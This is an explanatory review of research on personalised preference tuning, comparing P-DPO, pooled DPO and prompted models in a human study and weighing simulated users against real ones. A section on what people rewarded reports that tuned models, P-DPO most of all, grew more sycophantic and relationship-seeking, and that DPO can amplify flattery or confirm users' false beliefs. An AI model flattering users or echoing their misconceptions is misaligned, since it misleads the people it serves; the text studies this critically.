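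Lasting differences give a developer a reason to personalise, random variation is a reason to average more votes, and frequent abstentions are a reason to ask a clearer question or offer better answers. In simulations with 512 anonymous votes per question, Saravanan and colleagues could choose reliably among these actions only when they added both repeated questions and the option to abstain. With anonymous votes alone, their choices were little better than chance. The simulations followed the theory's assumptions exactly, and the method has not yet been tested with real annotators.

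Real annotators may break those assumptions. The formula treats one person's two choices as independent, but someone who remembers their earlier choice may repeat it to be consistent, which would make $\tau$ too large. People with no preference may also habitually pick whichever answer appears first. Randomising the order each time would make those choices random again.

A large $\tau$ shows that people differ on one question, but not whether those who agree on it also agree on others. EM-DPO looks for such patterns across questions, but it returns $K$ types even if people have no lasting differences. Asking the same people a small sample of the questions again before training would show whether their differences last.

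## Do real people prefer the personalised model?

Most tests of personalised models have used a language model to predict what a user would like, but Kirk and colleagues asked the users themselves. In September 2025 they brought back 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated answers for the PRISM dataset about two years earlier. These participants, born in 52 countries, compared a P-DPO model trained on their own ratings with three alternatives, without knowing which was which.

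### Four models side by side

The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to general preferences. For pooled DPO, the researchers trained it further on everyone's PRISM ratings. For P-DPO, they used the same ratings and settings but added a learned embedding for each user. The fourth model had no further training and received a description of the participant in its prompt. Some descriptions listed only demographic details, while others added the participant's stated preferences and a GPT-4o summary of their past choices. This prompted model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters.

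The comparison between P-DPO and pooled DPO is the most informative about personalisation, because both models were trained on the same ratings but only P-DPO was given the raters' identities.

Each participant completed four rounds. One round had an open topic, and the other three were about the participant's values, a controversial issue and emotional wellbeing, the last of which was not an original PRISM topic. In each round, participants wrote an opening message, saw all four answers and chose their favourite. They then talked to every model for at least two minutes in total, ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The last three columns below are relative to the base model.

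| Model | First answer chosen | Odds of top rank | Rating | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | 31.8% | 1.70 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled DPO | 28.5% | 1.60 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalised prompting | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the base model on every measure, while prompting did worse than giving the model no information. P-DPO's lead over pooled DPO was much smaller. P-DPO ranked above pooled DPO in 51% of the final rankings, and the difference in top ranks was well within chance. The differences in first choices and in price narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the prices were hypothetical.

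Only the ratings showed a significant gap, of 1.46 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.8 points, while a participant's ratings typically varied by about 22 points for reasons unrelated to the model or the topic. The gap also depends on how technical failures are handled. These affected 6.7% of conversations and were most common with pooled DPO, and a failure on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The 1.46-point estimate is statistically adjusted for these failures. Dropping the affected conversations instead gives a gap of 0.9 points, and dropping every participant who saw a failure gives 0.4. The advantage of tuning over the base model holds in all these checks.

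Participants also chose which of the models' first answers felt most personalised to them. Pooled DPO had no information about them, yet its odds of being chosen were 1.51 times the base model's, not significantly different from P-DPO's 1.62. The prompted model did have their details, but its odds were only 0.80 times the base model's. The answer that felt most personalised was also the favourite in 79% of rounds. Asking people how personalised an answer feels is therefore a poor test of whether the model has tailored it to them.

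### Longer answers win

The researchers told every model to keep its answers to about 50 words, but the tuned models wrote more than the others. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters would multiply their odds by about 1.25, which is most of their advantage over the base model.

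Kirk and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with answer length as an added variable, to estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. The table shows each tuned model's advantage over the base model before and after this adjustment.

| Measure | Pooled DPO | Adjusted | P-DPO | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice (odds) | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
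| Top rank (odds) | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Rating (points) | 4.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

They conclude that length explains more of pooled DPO's advantage than of P-DPO's, and that learning about individuals brings benefits beyond longer text. The first row fits this conclusion, since adjusting for length almost removes pooled DPO's advantage and leaves P-DPO a small one. But the adjustment divides both models' odds by about 1.28, so pooled DPO ends up near 1 only because it started lower. On the other two measures, P-DPO loses more than pooled DPO. The two end up equal in top ranks, and the gap in ratings halves to about 0.7 points.

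The adjustment can also remove too much. If a longer answer contains more useful advice, adjusting for length removes part of the reason people were right to prefer it. In the full conversations, preference may also affect length, because people write more to a model they like and get more text back. First answers avoid this second problem because the models wrote them before the conversations diverged.

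Length also explains most of the prompted model's disadvantage. After the adjustment for length, the prompted model was about as likely as the base model to win the first choice or the top rank, though its ratings were still 2 points lower. Kirk and colleagues describe their prompts as unoptimised and expect prompting to work better with the most capable models, so the result is weak evidence about the memory features of commercial assistants.

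### Why was the gap so small?

People may agree about most of what makes a short answer good. Pooled DPO achieved three quarters of P-DPO's gain in ratings. If participants had wanted opposite things, their ratings would have cancelled out and left pooled DPO close to the base model. But the original data may overstate this agreement, because PRISM's 50-word limit gave participants little chance to show whether they like long, detailed answers, which is one of the clearest ways users differ.

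A second possibility is that pooled DPO was already personalising to some extent. People differ in what they ask and how they ask it, so a model can learn which answers suit which prompts without any data on who wrote them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may have happened if participants returned to their old topics. The round on emotional wellbeing gives a rough check, because the models had not trained on that topic. If pooled DPO relied on familiar topics to personalise, P-DPO's lead should be larger in that round. Its lead in ratings was about 1.6 points there and 1.4 in the other rounds. This small difference is no sign of such an effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Pooled DPO could also have personalised using a person's writing style, which would carry over to any topic.

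There was also little data on each participant. They had given only about 46 ratings each, far fewer than the simulated annotators from whom P-DPO learned summary length. The age of the ratings is probably a smaller problem, because 92% of participants who reread their 2023 description of an ideal assistant agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

The method or the model may have been too weak. P-DPO described each user as a mixture of ten shared components, and training made a single pass through the data, updating only small adapters in an 8-billion-parameter model. A larger model would not necessarily help, because among the prompted models, participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version 6 points below the smaller one.

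It would have helped to separate these explanations if participants had also rated answers from the same P-DPO model with another user's embedding or the generic one. Liking those answers just as much would have shown that the embeddings captured little about them. If they had liked them clearly less, P-DPO would have learned real differences between users, and its small lead over pooled DPO would need another explanation. The experiment puts a fairly tight limit on what P-DPO gained from these data, but does not show how much a better method could gain.

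### What people rewarded

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits to find out how tuning had changed the models. Sycophancy meant flattering the user, agreeing too much and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend rather than a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant giving concrete content that fitted the user's situation. Tuning raised all three scores and made the models very slightly less willing to take a position.

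The next table shows how much each trait rose and the change in rating points associated with a one-unit increase in that trait when the others stayed the same. The last column is the product of these two numbers.

| Trait | Increase from tuning | Rating points per unit | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length (hundreds of characters) | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
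| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

These add up to about 6 points, and the two tuned models outscored the two untuned ones by an average of 6.9. The sum is rough, because the ratings might reflect other qualities that accompany these traits. It suggests the largest single improvement was worthwhile, but almost a third of the implied gain comes from flattery and friendliness, which people may enjoy without being better off.

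DPO can amplify such traits even if people favour them only mildly. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value in this experiment, the optimal policy squares the preference odds. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the tuned model would give the flattering one 69% of the time. If developers then collect new ratings from users of that model, the amplification can repeat. A similar pattern appeared on a smaller scale within conversations. When a participant became more sycophantic, the tuned models tended to become more so in their next reply, and the reverse also held.

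Knowing the user could make sycophancy worse, since a model has to know someone's opinions to agree with them reliably. P-DPO had the highest average scores of the four models for both sycophancy (3.1 out of 10) and relationship-seeking (3.6). A few minutes of conversation cannot show whether these behaviours do any harm. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that sycophantic models reduce prosocial behaviour and that repeated contact with relationship-seeking models can create emotional attachment.

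### Which methods do people accept?

Participants preferred stating what they want to letting a model infer it, but they found some kinds of inference much more acceptable than others.

| Source of information | Acceptability (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user has written | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
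| Facial expressions and eye movements | 36 |

Chat history, which many commercial systems use, scored 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control. P-DPO relies on ratings of answers, the second most acceptable source. Written instructions were the most acceptable source, but they formed part of the longer prompts that did poorly in the experiment, so a source that people accept does not necessarily work well. People who dislike rating answers are probably missing from the sample, because the participants had volunteered twice for studies that involved it.

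### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Tests with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so most researchers use simulations. A typical example is *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and Gabrys, 2025), in which a language model plays a user with a detailed personality, talks to the system under test and then scores how likeable the system's replies were.

Kirk and colleagues checked this approach by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's demographic details, values and stated preferences. In the easier version, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations. In the harder version, it held its own conversations before ranking them. The researchers used the match between participants' own ratings and their rankings in the same round as a ceiling.

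| Source of the prediction | Correct favourite | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 40% | 61% |
| Participant's own ratings | 69% | 79% |

Participants ranked P-DPO first about 31% of the time, so naming P-DPO in every round, regardless of the individual, would have done almost as well as the harder version.

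Both versions nevertheless closely matched the overall popularity of the four models, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Mistakes about individuals largely cancel out in an average, so a simulator can rank models correctly even if it predicts individual preferences very poorly. Four models are also too few for a high correlation to mean much. The harder version reproduced the human order, but the easier one put pooled DPO ahead of P-DPO. The two were nearly tied among real people, so this reversal is a minor error, but it shows that a simulation can't be trusted to decide between a personalised model and a pooled one when the two are close.

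Some of the errors were systematic. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position best only 7% of the time, whereas people only slightly preferred the last position. Real participants brought up abortion, immigration and recent news, while the simulated ones tended to discuss remote work and universal basic income. The simulated users were also far more flattering, scoring 3.4 for sycophancy against 1.2 for real users, and the models behaved differently in response.

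Better simulators than GPT-4o now exist, but newer evidence gives little reason to think that they have solved the problem. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites a test of 45 models in which even the strong ones did not simulate groups of people reliably. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users made AI agents look more successful on moderately difficult tasks, and less successful on the hardest ones, than real users in the United States did. That experiment measured whether agents completed tasks, not which answers people liked, but it also suggests that results from simulated users may not hold for real ones.

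### What this means for earlier results

Simulated annotators are still useful for testing an algorithm. When Li and colleagues made some annotators always prefer short summaries, they knew the right answer in advance and could check whether P-DPO found it. The tests of EM-DPO, which used annotators with opposed personalities, allow the same check. Such experiments can show that a method works when annotators differ strongly, but not how strongly real users differ.

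Simulated judgments are much weaker evidence that people would benefit than judgments from real people. In the first PRISM experiment, GPT-4o chose P-DPO over pooled DPO on 62% to 66% of samples, while the real participants in the later experiment preferred P-DPO only 51% of the time. The two experiments used different versions of the model, and the earlier one included participants' survey answers, so the simulated judge may not explain the whole difference. Even so, gaps of a few points between personalised methods should count for little when only a language model has judged them.

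Reward-model scores have a related limitation. They can show that a model becomes more harmless or more humorous, as judged by one fixed reward model, when its trade-off vector changes, but they don't show whether the change suits the person who asked for it. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* also cites a test in which even the best reward models struggled to capture individual preferences.

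A better simulation can remove some easy ways to score well. *APM* (2026) points out that a model can do well in the usual tests by being long, polite and cautious with everyone, or by relying on stereotypes about who likes what. It therefore links users' attributes to their preferences at random. If a coin toss decides whether the teachers in a test want long or short answers, a model that always writes long answers gains as often as it loses. Any model that ignores the user then has an expected score of zero, and a positive score means that the model has inferred something from the user's behaviour. This isolates the ability to learn preferences, but it cannot show whether real users' preferences are worth learning.

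Simulated labels can also distort training. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe that simulators predict some people's preferences better than others', so DPO on simulated labels serves some people worse. Their method uses a limited number of human labels for the comparisons where the simulator is probably most wrong, with extra priority for people it represents badly. With true labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained models closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between using only simulated labels and only true ones. But the "true" labels in these training experiments were also synthetic, so the method still needs to be tested with real people.

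### Other tests with people

Few studies have asked people to judge personalised answers, and most of them lack a comparison with pooled training. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, had 28 volunteers compare personalised answers only with GPT-4o's default answers. Their method beat a single pooled reward model by about 10 percentage points on PRISM prompts, but in that test language models supplied both the labels and the judgments.

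Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested prompting with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took facts about real users from old chat logs, kept those that annotators considered relevant to a new prompt, and had each model answer it with and without these facts. Annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than the generic ones. Even the best models' average ratings were only slightly above neutral, and personalisation made the answers of two open models worse. Prompting also did poorly with the PRISM participants, though the models in that study were much weaker.

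Three annotators rated the answers in that study, rather than the users whose facts went into the prompts. They could notice when an answer used a fact clumsily, but they could only guess whether the user would have liked it. Their ratings correlated at 0.33 with one another. The best language-model judge correlated at 0.37 with the human ratings, and specially trained reward models at about 0.3. These figures are low partly because the annotators disagreed with one another. A clearer fault of the language-model judges is that they all gave personalised answers higher scores than people did. Several open models also favoured answers that explicitly mentioned the user's details, such as an interest in machine learning, while people were almost indifferent to such mentions.

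*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) had real users judge their own results from a tool that tailors research reports to a scientist's papers and interests. Interviews revealed problems that the automatic tests had missed. Four language-model judges, given examples, were no better at predicting which parts of the output users had disliked than a rule that always gave the most common answer.

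### What should stay the same for everyone?

P-DPO learns any pattern in a person's choices, whether it concerns style or substance. If someone consistently prefers answers that confirm a false belief, the personal term in the loss rewards the model for confirming it. Rafailov and colleagues object to models reproducing popular misconceptions, and their objection applies here too.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of where personalisation might stop. An untrained model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. After training on the annotators' judgments, its output stated that the attribute "should not change the factual answer". A user's background can still affect the wording, the examples and the level of detail. In general, the annotators wanted much less personalisation. They marked about 20% of facts about a user as relevant to a given prompt, while the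 models marked 40% to 60%.

Many participants in the PRISM experiment asked for similar limits in their written instructions. Common themes included honesty, factual accuracy, freedom from bias and warnings about danger. But the same group rated more sycophantic answers higher, so a model trained only on their ratings could depart from what they had asked for. Kirk and colleagues therefore warn against optimising for immediate approval, which could distort people's expectations of disagreement and narrow the range of views they encounter.

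Developers could adapt MODPO to build such limits into training. A reward model for accuracy and safety could supply the same margin for every user, while each user's comparisons determined the rest of the reward. A strong enough personal preference could still outweigh the shared part, so developers would have to make that part large or enforce a minimum separately.

It is harder to set a single standard for safety than for accuracy. Whether a statement is true does not depend on who is asking, but participants' instructions ranged from strict filtering of harmful content to as little restriction as possible, so any common safety standard will conflict with some of them.
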